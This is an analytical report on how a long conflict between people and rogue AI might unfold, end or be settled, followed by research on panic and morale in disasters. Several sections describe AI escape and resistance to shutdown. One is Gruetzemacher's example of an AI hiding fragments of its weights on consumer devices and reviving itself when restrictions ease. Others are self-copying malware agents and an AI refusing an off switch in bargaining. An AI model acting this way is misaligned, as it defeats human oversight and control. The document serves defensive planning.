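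The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a scenario running from 2024 to about 2045. The largest models stay under control throughout and there is no war with AI, so the story is mostly about people misusing it. Leaked AI agents spread as intelligent malware in the mid-2020s, and governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Over the next two decades, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, tax revenue falls and regulators lose track of the economy. By the 2040s, many Americans live in company towns that scan vehicles at checkpoints, test waste water for engineered pathogens and filter all network traffic. Militias and drug cartels roam outside the secure zones, and few people leave them. The scenario ends with engineers about to switch on a superintelligent system that no institution is strong enough to stop.

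In these stories, stronger AIs bring shorter conflicts. U3 needs months to win, while the self-copying agents and intelligent malware cause trouble for years because they can't win but can't be eliminated either. U3's victims face plague and collapse. People in the slower scenarios still go to work, but they deal with fraud, power cuts, identity checks and services that get a little worse each year, and they might not think of this as a conflict.

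These scenarios are not evidence about what will happen. Mukobi expected most of the story's guesses to be wrong, and the dates for ALICE's escape, U3's pathogens and the first 100,000 rogue AIs have all passed without any sign of them. Detail also makes a story feel more likely, even though each added event lowers its probability. If a plot needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole plot has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Scenarios are more useful for checking plans. A country that had prepared only for U3 would have vaccines and shelters, but might have no way for people to prove to a bank that they are human.

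### Forms a long conflict could take

The scenarios suggest at least four forms of long conflict, and human wars could make each of them worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which covers civil and proxy wars, cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A rogue AI would therefore probably emerge while many wars were already under way. The paper's argument about loss of control applies only if the people fighting those wars obtain highly capable AI.

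The mildest form is a chronic attack on networks, as in Ånestrand's timeline. Many fairly weak AI copies steal, sabotage and spread, and governments limit the damage but never end the attack. War would give the copies places to hide. Even if someone traced an attack to a computer in a war zone, there might be nobody with the legal authority, physical access and security to switch it off. Few war zones contain large data centres, but these copies wouldn't need one.

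Repeated outbreaks would be harder on morale. People would shut the AI down, reconnect their networks and resume normal life, and months later it would return from a copy they had missed. With each round, they might become better practised or less willing to accept another shutdown. Inspectors would struggle most to rule out surviving copies in places they couldn't reach because of fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring could make war zones easier to observe, but satellite images can't show what software a computer is running.

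A rogue AI could also work through human allies, as U3 does with its gangs and cults. An armed group that is losing a war may accept help without asking where it comes from. A government worn down by a long war may use AI to replace missing officials in intelligence, coordination and even decision-making. If that AI is misaligned, it gains information and authority without having to steal either. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges that commanders might become more cautious in wartime and prefer slower systems they can rely on.

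Armed groups can adopt a new weapon quickly. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. After this rise, Ukrainian investigators looked into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Experienced drone pilots would be useful allies for an AI without robots.

The main enemy of a rogue AI might be another AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* rewrites "AI 2027" on the assumption that its misaligned system, Agent-4, would not "go down without a fight". People in such a conflict might struggle to tell who was attacking them. A blackout could be caused by a rogue AI, an enemy state's AI, an accident between two systems that were each behaving as intended, or an ordinary fault such as a fallen tree on a power line. If governments were already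 at war with each other, mistaking the cause would be more likely and more dangerous, because each would already have an enemy to blame.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with people's, and the skill to anticipate an opponent's moves. Goldstein concludes that the usual reasons for peace might well be missing.

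Suppose that people and an AI both want something worth 1 in total, such as control of the world's computing power. The AI would win a war with probability 0.3. War would reduce the payoff to people by 0.2 and to the AI by 0.1.

- If they fight, the AI can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- People can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The AI does better than war with any share above 0.2. People do better than war if they keep more than 0.5, which leaves the AI less than 0.5. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 is therefore better than war for both. In general, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning, the range of such deals runs from *p* minus the AI's losses from fighting to *p* plus people's losses from fighting. The width of the range is the sum of those losses, here 0.3.

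The range of deals that both sides prefer to war can vanish if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while people put the AI's chance at 0.3. The AI will hold out for at least 0.6 of what is in dispute, but people will offer no more than 0.5. No deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds people's estimate of that chance by more than the total that both sides would lose by fighting.

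Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of military victory, and there is no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. An AI's plans are hard to read from its internal workings, and people and AI may analyse the same facts differently. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. Some people may be so sure that AI is only a tool that they see no need to bargain with it.

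Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and that a war would inflict losses worth 0.1 on the AI and 0.2 on people. Once the AI is stronger, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will demand at least 0.7 and leave people no more than 0.3. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A deal at today's odds would suit both sides better than war, but nothing obliges the AI to honour that deal once it is stronger, so people prefer to fight now. This happens whenever the AI's chance of winning is going to rise by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here it rises by 0.5, and the losses total 0.3.

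The AI could try to keep the peace by letting people have everything until it grew stronger. This can work if the period that follows is short, but not if it is long. Suppose there is a stake worth 1 every year, the AI becomes stronger after one year, and the losses from war are the same each year. War would give people 0.5 a year, while peace would give them 1 in the first year and at most 0.3 a year after that. If only one year follows the change, people get up to 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 from peace and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from war, so the offer works. If ten years follow, they get at most 1 + (10 × 0.3) = 4 from peace and 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 from war, so it fails.

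States have attacked rivals to stop them from becoming more dangerous later. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. People may have a stronger motive to strike an AI early, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and AI systems could speed up their own development. An AI that expected such a strike might attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes this as a game with two stable outcomes. In one, people trust the AI and it cooperates. In the other, each side attacks because it expects the other to.

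### Why the fighting might go on for years

These arguments explain why a war might start, but not why it would last. Disagreement about who is stronger explains a very long war poorly, since both sides gradually learn the answer by fighting. Distrust can last much longer. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that an inability to make binding promises can be the main cause of a conflict, even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

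Research on civil wars supports this. Barbara Walter reported in 1997 that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter attributed the difference to disarmament. Armies that fight another state can go home and keep their weapons, but rebels in a civil war usually have to give theirs up and then live under the government they were fighting, which may go back on its promises. Settlements were more likely to hold when an outside power guaranteed them.

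A rogue AI would face an extreme version of this problem. To make peace, it might have to reveal where its copies were and let people delete most of them, while people might have to reconnect the networks they had cut. Whichever side went first would be vulnerable if the other broke the deal. Goldstein points out that some of the things a deal would most likely cover would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

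Fearon also found in 2004 that civil wars tended to last longer when rebels earned much of their money from contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca. The AI systems in Ånestrand's timeline that fund themselves through fraud and odd jobs would have a similar advantage. David Cunningham found in 2006 that civil wars lasted longer when more of the parties had the power to block a settlement. A million rogue AIs with different goals might have no leader who could agree to a settlement for all of them, and any of them could carry on after the others stopped.

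Civil wars are an imperfect comparison. Rebels can tire of fighting because they need food, grow old and have families who want them home. An AI has none of these reasons to tire, though it does need electricity and hardware. Governments have also never fought rebels whose abilities might double within a year. Such rapid growth makes distrust a bigger obstacle to a settlement than it was in the civil wars Walter and Fearon studied. It also makes a long stalemate less likely, because the AI might soon become strong enough to win.

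Goldstein also worries that the two sides would find it hard to limit the fighting. The paper uses a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

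In human wars, obvious dividing lines help create that confidence. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, lists coastlines, national borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Such limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities, territory or civilians, so people couldn't offer to spare its civilians if it spared theirs. And if its data centres stood inside human cities, people could hardly bomb them without killing their neighbours.

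### Could people make a deal more likely?

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each of these problems. War games, better tests of AI abilities, and research on how AI systems work internally would help both sides agree about the odds. Limits on the growth of AI abilities would make deals easier to trust. In the worked example, if a cap holds the AI's future chance of winning to 0.5 instead of 0.8, the AI can demand only 0.4 later, which leaves people 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 they can expect from fighting now, so they have no reason to attack.

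Other proposals try to give people and AI more in common. Governments could separate military AI systems from civilian ones, or publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. They could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border that the two sides could fight over and respect. Property rights, trade and a say in democratic politics would give AI systems something to lose in a war. Goldstein also suggests varying the designs of AI systems to make it harder for them to unite against people.

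Capping abilities and diversifying designs seem the safest of these ideas, since they would be useful even if no AI ever wanted to bargain. The others are riskier under the bargaining model, because a misaligned AI could use land, money or political influence to improve its chances in a later war. Most of the proposals would also need to be in place before the fighting began, since a government under attack is unlikely to offer its attacker concessions such as citizenship.

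The bargaining model is also of little use if one side is far stronger. If an AI were almost certain to win while losing very little, it would demand nearly everything, and any deal that both sides preferred to war would leave people with almost nothing. Goldstein accepts this and compares such an AI to a person who steps on an anthill. The model is meant for the wide middle range in which AI is strong enough to be dangerous but not to ignore people, which is also where a long conflict is possible.

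### How it could end

People might eliminate the rogue AI, which would mean destroying or disabling every copy that could start again. Most plans aim for this ending. Elimination would be easiest against an AI that needed large data centres.

The two sides might instead remain apart for good. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario where people restore the electricity but leave networks and consumer devices disconnected indefinitely. The AI might survive in some form but have no way to spread. People would be safe as long as nobody reconnected anything important, which could be hard to enforce over decades and across borders. Goldstein's Antarctic AI state would also separate the two sides, but the AI would operate openly behind a border.

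A settlement would divide resources or powers between people and AI. Ånestrand's timeline ends with two politically balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system together, supervised by superintelligent AI bound by treaty. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a treaty that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources of space and a rival AI to 50%, and leaves the rest to people. An AI called Consensus-1 enforces the limits with robotic police. Both treaties solve Walter's problem by making an AI the guarantor, but people would have to trust a guarantor stronger than themselves.

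People might also get poor terms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models agreements between people and AI at different levels of power. If an AI has strong bargaining power and doesn't care about people, an agreement can leave people below their baseline, even when the AI depends on them completely. Workers who keep an AI's power stations running might therefore get less from it than their importance suggests. In the model, people who value being able to correct the AI come out ahead only if it cares enough about them to accept correction.

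Finally, people could lose. They might surrender in return for vaccines, as U3 offers, or they might lose after an apparent success. A society might hold off one rogue AI for years but end up with weak courts, an empty treasury and exhausted officials, as in the Foundation for American Innovation's scenario. It might then be unable to control the next system. How a society gets through the conflict could therefore matter as much as whether it beats that AI.

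### How would anyone know it was over?

Even if people had destroyed every copy of a rogue AI, they would struggle to prove it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing a rogue AI and neutralising it. A contained AI can't do much harm, but it may still exist. If people lift the restrictions too soon, they face roughly the same threat again, though the AI may have learned from its failure.

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI might prepare for this. Before people contained it, the AI could split its weights into pieces and hide them on many consumer devices. A small program would watch the news for signs that governments were relaxing their restrictions. It would then restart the AI across those devices, using a prompt the AI had written in advance. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to try this, even though the revived AI would run very slowly and hiding the pieces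 would take stolen passwords or a lot of human help.

Failing to find any more copies of the AI would be weak evidence of victory, because a surviving copy could be dormant. Suppose that after the last known copy is shut down, experts think there is a 50% chance that another survives. If a surviving copy were active, investigators might have a 20% chance of finding it each month. After a year without finding anything, they could lower their estimate to about 6%. But if the copy were dormant and they had only a 1% chance of finding it each month, the same year would lower their estimate only to about 47%.

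Health officials faced an easier version of this problem with smallpox. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after two years of searching for further cases. The search worked because smallpox causes a distinctive rash and has no animal host. A dormant AI file causes no symptoms, and another program could activate it after the search ends.

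Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by RAND's Michael Vermeer for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy a rogue AI. But the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so people might win the conflict and then have to work out how to control it. Vermeer also proposed "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing resources a rogue AI needs, though he was unsure whether they could compete with it.

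The surest way to remove the AI would be to replace the networks and computers where it could be hiding. Gruetzemacher thinks this would make it nearly certain that the AI was gone, but that governments would be unlikely to do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. If the damage were less severe, they would probably reconnect the old machines without being sure the AI was gone.

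## Do people panic when disaster strikes?

Research on disasters since the 1950s suggests that people usually do not panic. But most of the evidence covers only the first hours or days of an emergency, and none of it comes from a conflict with AI. Shutting down the networks that a rogue AI uses could also leave people without phones, card payments or electricity, and an official who expects the public to panic may delay the shutdown or hide the reason for it.

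### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, people use "panic" for almost any strong fear or hurried reaction. In 1954, the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli defined it more narrowly, as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for reason or their ties to others. His later paper, *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), gives the example of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves.

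By this definition, fear alone isn't panic, because a frightened person can still think clearly and help others. Flight isn't always panic either, since running out of a burning building is sensible. A family that hoards a month's supply of rice isn't fleeing, and it may be acting sensibly for itself while leaving less for its neighbours.

Witnesses rarely distinguish panic from other reactions to a disaster. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, a fire official reported "absolute unrestrained panic" inside. But the rest of the official's statement, quoted in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004), was about how hard it was to stop people from going into the building.

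News reports can mislead too. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas in 1961, newspapers said that more than 100,000 people were fleeing "in near panic". According to Auf der Heide, 70% to 80% of the people on Galveston Island stayed there, and some boasted of beach parties. In 1973 a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and other media soon reported widespread panic. According to Quarantelli, a systematic survey later found that less than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast, less than 1% had acted on it and nobody had fled.

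### Fires, storms and tornadoes

Early disaster research in the United States was largely about nuclear war. Officials wanted to know whether people would panic after an atomic attack, so they paid social scientists to study ordinary disasters. Charles Fritz, who had worked on the US government's survey of wartime bombing, led teams from the University of Chicago that interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. They found far more mutual help than panic. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), researchers had concluded by the 1960s that survivors did much of the search and rescue themselves and that communities usually suspended old quarrels during the emergency.

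The University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center later studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. P. G. Wood collected interviews and questionnaires from more than 2,000 people involved in 952 building fires. Most tried to get out, fight the fire or warn others. About 5% did something that increased their own risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour.

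One of the deadliest cases was a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which British newspapers blamed on panic. Almost all the deaths occurred in one room, which held three times as many people as its exits could handle. Comedians on its stage kept performing after staff announced the fire. In a survey of survivors, 76% of customers said staff had helped them get out. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, notes that some people pushed, yelled and jumped over tables when they met locked doors, but most remained orderly even then.

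People in danger more often leave too late than too early. According to Auf der Heide, they usually disbelieve a warning at first, then look for confirmation from broadcasts, friends or neighbours. Mawson (2005) argues in *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* that people under threat typically seek out familiar people and places, sometimes delaying their escape until it is almost too late.

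Loyalty to companions can therefore be deadly. In 2003 a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 of the 465 people inside. Many women were near the stage while the men they had come with were at the bar, and they lost time looking for each other in thick smoke. Aguirre and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.86) between the size of a group and its members' chances of dying. People who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate.

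### The forecasts for the Blitz

In 1938, a group of London psychiatrists warned the British government that bombing would cause three psychiatric casualties for every physical one, or three to four million cases in the first six months. German aircraft bombed London nightly for eight months from September 1940, according to The Psychologist, but the city recorded only about two cases of "bomb neurosis" a week in the first three months.

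Planners were wrong partly because they overestimated the bombing. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians, far fewer than they had feared. But three psychiatric cases for each death would still have meant about 129,000 cases, without counting any for the injured.

The low count probably leaves out a lot of distress. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Durodie, Jones and colleagues, 2004) notes that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. Some of the strain may also have appeared as physical complaints, such as indigestion without an ulcer. Even so, the paper concludes that planners had underestimated people's adaptability and resourcefulness, and that the long war gave many civilians something constructive to do.

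*Public Panic and Morale*, a later paper by Durodie, Jones and colleagues, cautions that German bombers could not deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area, so most civilians were likely to survive. A rogue AI that cut off water or power across a whole country, by contrast, would affect most people. But people rarely panicked even in German and Japanese cities that were bombed much more heavily. Clarke (2002) reports that American investigators found little chaos there, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

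### Why strangers help one another

On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus in London. Many survivors waited in dark, smoky tunnels without knowing when help would come. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher studied accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. According to Aguirre's summary of their findings, people still believed they were in danger, but they felt united and took risks to help others, including strangers.

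Older theories attribute such behaviour to ties that existed before the disaster. One holds that people keep following everyday rules, such as courtesy and respect for the elderly. Another holds that people stay close to their family and friends. Neither explains well why passengers who had never met would risk their lives for each other.

Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves*, propose that shared danger creates a new bond between people. A bomb in a train carriage threatens every passenger, whatever their age, job or religion. The passengers come to see themselves as sharing one fate and start thinking in terms of "us" rather than "me". They then care more about one another's safety and expect others to do the same, which makes it easier to form a queue, share water or carry the injured.

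To test this, they interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Those who had felt strongly part of the crowd described more mutual help than those who had not. But receiving help may make someone feel part of a group, and interviews after the event can't show which came first. Scientific American describes virtual-reality simulations of fires that also support the theory, though the participants were not in real danger.

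If the theory is right, people should help one another less when a danger divides them. A rogue AI might shut off the heating in one district but not the next, or pay some residents to work for it. People might then form several rival groups instead of a single large one, even before the AI sent messages to turn them against each other.

### A day without power in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit Spain and Portugal, along with Andorra and parts of southern France. It left more than 50 million people without electricity, according to González del Pozo (2025), and disrupted transport, telecommunications and healthcare. Most people had power again by the next morning.

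Within days of the blackout, Spain's public polling institute, CIS, surveyed people in the affected areas. In *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025), it reports that 78% said they had not been afraid, and 88.2% rated the behaviour of their neighbours and the people they met as good or very good. Only 3.8% rated it as bad or very bad. About 62% listened to the radio that day. Almost half already owned a battery-powered radio, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one.

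About 29% of women and 14% of men said they had been afraid, although men may have been less willing to admit it. González del Pozo also found more fear among young adults and unemployed people, and more preparation among people with higher education.

Losing contact with others was a serious problem. The Portugal News (2025) reports that a complaints website surveyed about 3,000 people in Portugal, and 84.1% named the lack of communications as their main difficulty. People who use a complaints website may not be typical, but more than half of Spaniards in the CIS survey also named working phones among the things they missed most.

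Many people also suspected an attack or believed false stories. CIS found that 26.6% blamed a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack. *Majorities of the Spanish and UK public exposed to climate disinformation* (Monzón, 2025) describes a later survey in which 70% of Spaniards believed at least one false story about the cause. A coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Still, it seems that people can treat their neighbours well even when they are badly mistaken about what caused a blackout.

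The blackout is probably the best recent guide to the first day of an emergency shutdown, but it is of little use for predicting the second week because the power came back before most households ran short of food or medicine.

### When officials expect panic

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes how powerful people can fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. In this report, "elite panic" means harmful overreaction by officials who expect the public to panic. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". They rely on examples, including their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. These examples cannot show how often officials behave this way.

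Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, is the best-known case. On 1 September the city's police chief spoke publicly of rapes and beatings, and a few days later the mayor told Oprah Winfrey that evacuees had watched "hooligans killing people" (Crime + Investigation, *Does Crime Really Increase After a Natural Disaster?*, 2026). Tierney and colleagues studied two weeks of coverage in three newspapers and found that it compared the city first to a riot and then to a war zone. Reports of multiple murders and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter, turned out to be groundless.

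These stories affected the rescue. Within three days of the storm's arrival, the governor and the mayor ordered public safety officers to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on saving lives. Military police searched hundreds of evacuees at the convention centre as if they were criminal suspects. Tierney and colleagues think curfews probably also stopped neighbours and relatives from helping one another. On 4 September, police officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the city's Danziger Bridge, killing two, and later tried to cover it up.

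Tierney and colleagues called their analysis preliminary, and they had no solid data on how much looting took place. *Hurricanes and Crime*, by the security company Pinkerton, cites research by Frailing and Harper, who found that burglaries rose by almost 200% in the month after Katrina. Pinkerton has a commercial interest in high crime figures, and some of the "burglars" may have been taking food from closed shops. But the false reports of murder don't show that theft was rare. Card payments could fail in a conflict with AI, so police would need to know in advance how to treat hungry people who take food they can't pay for.

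Fear of panic can also delay warnings. Auf der Heide describes advice to keep the band playing if a fire breaks out, and to put telephones where the public can't overhear calls to the fire department. As COVID-19 spread in early 2020, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives. He later said he had done this to avoid panic.

Such beliefs are hard to correct. Tierney and colleagues observe that if soldiers arrive after a disaster and no looting follows, reporters tend to credit the soldiers. In a survey by Drury and others, police officers and civilian safety professionals endorsed the ideas of mass panic and civil disorder, even though they also agreed that crowds are resilient in emergencies.

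According to Auf der Heide, people are more likely to act on a warning from a credible source that says exactly who is at risk and what to do. In the Spanish survey, 38.4% of those who found the government's information insufficient wanted to know more about the cause, and 26.3% wanted to know more about when the power would return. A government planning an emergency shutdown could prepare much of this information beforehand. But a rogue AI could read the announcement too, so officials would sometimes have a good reason for secrecy other than fear of panic.

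### When people do panic

Panic does happen. Auf der Heide lists four conditions that usually have to occur together:

- an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space
- escape routes that seem to be closing quickly
- no apparent way to survive except flight
- nobody available to help

Panic also requires some hope of escape. Quarantelli notes that people who believe they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine, do not panic.

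In 1974 a terrorist bomb exploded in a room at the Tower of London while a researcher, D. D. Smith, was there. After observing the response and interviewing survivors, Smith judged that a quarter of the 80 people in the room had panicked and another quarter had acted in a confused way. A power cut at home meets none of the four conditions, but one in a packed underground station might meet them all if smoke spread and the exits jammed.

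Survivors' accounts may also make crowds look better than they were. The dead can't describe who pushed past them, and people who behaved badly have reasons to stay silent or remember events differently. At the Station nightclub, survivors said they hadn't panicked but people around them had. The state's chief medical officer, however, told Aguirre that the bodies had none of the injuries a violent struggle would cause. Aguirre and a colleague looked at hundreds of videos of the 2017 Mexico City earthquake and saw no violence, and only three or four people overcome by screaming or crying. Their analysis is preliminary, and the videos may not be representative because people chose which ones to post.

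Some critics think researchers have defined panic so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Ma (2011) defines individual panic as "disorganization due to fear", finds it in all major crowd disasters, and uses 48 stampedes on Chinese campuses to argue that panic helps start them. Much of this dispute is about what the word means. A frightened crowd can crush people on a staircase even if nobody in it is selfish or irrational, and a building's designer has to prevent the crush whether or not it counts as panic.

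Looting can spread widely under some conditions, though it isn't panic either. People looted more than 1,600 shops in New York during a blackout that lasted about a day in July 1977. Large-scale looting also broke out on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, but not in other places the storm hit. Quarantelli, who investigated, pointed to the near-total destruction of buildings, the collapse of public agencies and the lack of any news about when help would come. St Croix also had high crime and bitter class and racial divisions before the storm. A long conflict could produce several of these conditions, especially in places where people already distrusted the authorities.

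### Runs on shops and banks

Shops can run out of food without anyone losing self-control. Suppose households in a town normally buy a week's food every week, and shops receive a week's supply and hold another half-week's in reserve. If every household buys one extra week's food, demand doubles, but the shops have only one and a half weeks' worth. They run out even though nobody has bought more than a fortnight's food. If only 40% of households buy extra, demand rises to 1.4 weeks' worth, which the shops can just meet.

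Bank runs work in a similar way. Suppose a bank can pay out 20% of its deposits at once but would have to sell its loans at a ruinous loss to pay more. A customer has no reason to withdraw if few others are expected to, but one who expects a rush should try to withdraw before the others. If enough customers do this, they will cause the failure they fear. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

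Research on fires and storms offers little reassurance about runs on shops and banks. Quarantelli deliberately left financial panics out of the 2001 review. During a cyberattack, people might calmly help their neighbours and also calmly empty their bank accounts. Deposit insurance usually gives customers less reason to withdraw their money, but it might not if they feared that an AI had altered the records of what the bank owed them.

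### Dangers that people cannot see

A rogue AI might not be visible the way a flood or fire is. Auf der Heide notes that when a threat is unfamiliar or invisible, as radiation is, people sometimes treat vague warnings as if the worst were likely. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, officials advised about 3,500 pregnant women and young children to leave, but more than 100,000 people left. Researchers call this an evacuation shadow. Leaving was a reasonable precaution for people who didn't trust what officials told them, but their cars could still block roads that others needed.

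Hospitals can face the same problem. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, about 5,500 people sought care and roughly 1,000 had moderate or severe symptoms, a ratio of between five and six to one. In a talk reported by The Psychologist, the historian Edgar Jones said that 450 people sought care for each one who needed it, which suggested a level of panic. His figure seems far too high. Asking for a check-up after possible exposure to nerve gas is sensible, but thousands of such requests can overwhelm a hospital. If a rogue AI tampered with medicines or tap water, far more people might need reassurance than treatment.

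The length of the danger also matters. The research on fires and the London bombings covers minutes and hours, the Spanish survey covers less than a day, and the work on Katrina covers about two weeks. Of the studies described here, only those of wartime bombing deal with months of repeated attack. Auf der Heide also mentions that the usual rise in community spirit may not occur in chronic disasters involving hazardous substances. People in a contaminated town may argue for years about who has been harmed and who is to blame, and people who suspected that copies of an AI were still hiding in their networks might do the same.

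## Can a society hold together for years under attack?

Several societies have continued to function through years of bombing or siege, though morale was usually much lower than their governments admitted. Strangers often help each other in the first days of a disaster, but that is a poor predictor of how they will behave in the second year. By then the helpers are tired, people have noticed who is suffering less than they are, and whether they stay united depends a lot on whom they blame. All the evidence comes from floods, an oil spill and wars between people, so some of it may not apply to a conflict with AI.

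### Why help runs short

Neighbours and relatives usually rush to help after a flood or storm. But according to the social support deterioration model, the disaster also reduces the support that people normally count on. For example, friends lose their spare rooms, neighbours move away, and clubs and churches stop meeting. People come to expect less help from one another just as their need for it grows, and this makes them more depressed than their losses alone would.

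*A test of the social support deterioration model* (1993), by the psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris, used data from 222 older adults in a statewide study who gave one interview before a severe flood and two after it. These data were unusually good because most disaster research starts after the event, when researchers can't tell whether lonely victims were already lonely.

Kaniasty and Norris tested whether the flood led to depression both directly and through lost social support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy losses add 4 points to a person's depression score directly. They also cut the person's support by 2 points, and each lost point adds 1.5 to the depression score. The total harm is 4 + (2 × 1.5) = 7 points, of which 3 come from lost support. The study found this indirect effect both soon after the flood and later. It came through declines in people's general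 connectedness and in the help they expected from outside the family. Kaniasty and Norris found no sign of it for help from relatives. The harmful loss of support was therefore among the wider circle of friends and acquaintances, whom a town also needs to run a shelter or share out fuel.

Planners may be able to block the second route even when they can't prevent the damage. In *Received and perceived social support in times of stress* (1996), Norris and Kaniasty followed 498 victims of Hurricane Hugo and 404 victims of Hurricane Andrew for two years or more. The help victims received counteracted the fall in how much help they expected later. But Kaniasty and Norris report in *In search of altruistic community* (1995) that after Hugo, Black and less educated victims received less help than white or more educated people who had suffered just as much.

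These studies probably understate how fast support would wear out in a conflict with a rogue AI. A hurricane is gone in a day and help arrives from places it missed, but a rogue AI might attack again every few months and leave few places untouched to send help.

### Low spirits and steady work in Germany

About a third of German civilians lived through Allied bombing in the Second World War. For the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), investigators interviewed 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945, in 34 towns, some heavily bombed and some not bombed at all. Social scientists read 500 of the interviews in full and judged that the share of people with high morale had fallen from 32% at the start of the war to 6% at the end, while the share with low morale had risen from 17% to 78%. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters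 of Germans thought the war was lost.

Germans kept working under Allied bombing. According to official German figures, arms production was 25% higher in 1944 than in 1943 and began to fall only in August 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey wrote in its summary report that Germans "continued to work efficiently as long as the physical means of production remained".

The morale volume gives a less favourable account. At Ford's plant in Cologne, which bombs barely damaged, the share of planned working hours lost rose from 7.2% in 1939 to 28% in 1944. The share averaged 7.4% in a sample of British war plants during the raids of spring 1941. German managers often disguised absences as sick leave, because workers arrested by the police might never come back. Factories hid the effect of the lost hours for a time by standardising products and moving work into larger plants.

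Germans kept turning up for work partly out of fear, and partly out of habit and the need for wages. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. A democracy could not use terror in this way, so we can learn little from German output about how long free people with equally low morale would keep working.

The investigators found that morale differed most between towns that were not bombed and towns that were bombed a little. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the same size that were bombed much less, partly because the most demoralised people had left and partly because those who stayed had become apathetic. The investigators concluded that the Allies would have lowered morale more by spreading the same bombs over as many places as possible. Software attacks can easily be spread that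 way, so a rogue AI that disrupted every town slightly might lower a country's morale more than one that ruined a single city.

Bombing made Germans angry, but mostly with their own leaders, who had started the air war and couldn't stop the raids. About a third of those interviewed blamed the Allies, and about half did not. In unbombed towns, 62% believed Germany's leaders had wanted what was best for the people, compared with 48% in heavily bombed towns. Germans also resented one another. When bombs fell on Berlin in January 1943, the security police in Krefeld, a Rhineland town that had suffered early in the war, noted "especially great satisfaction" among the residents.

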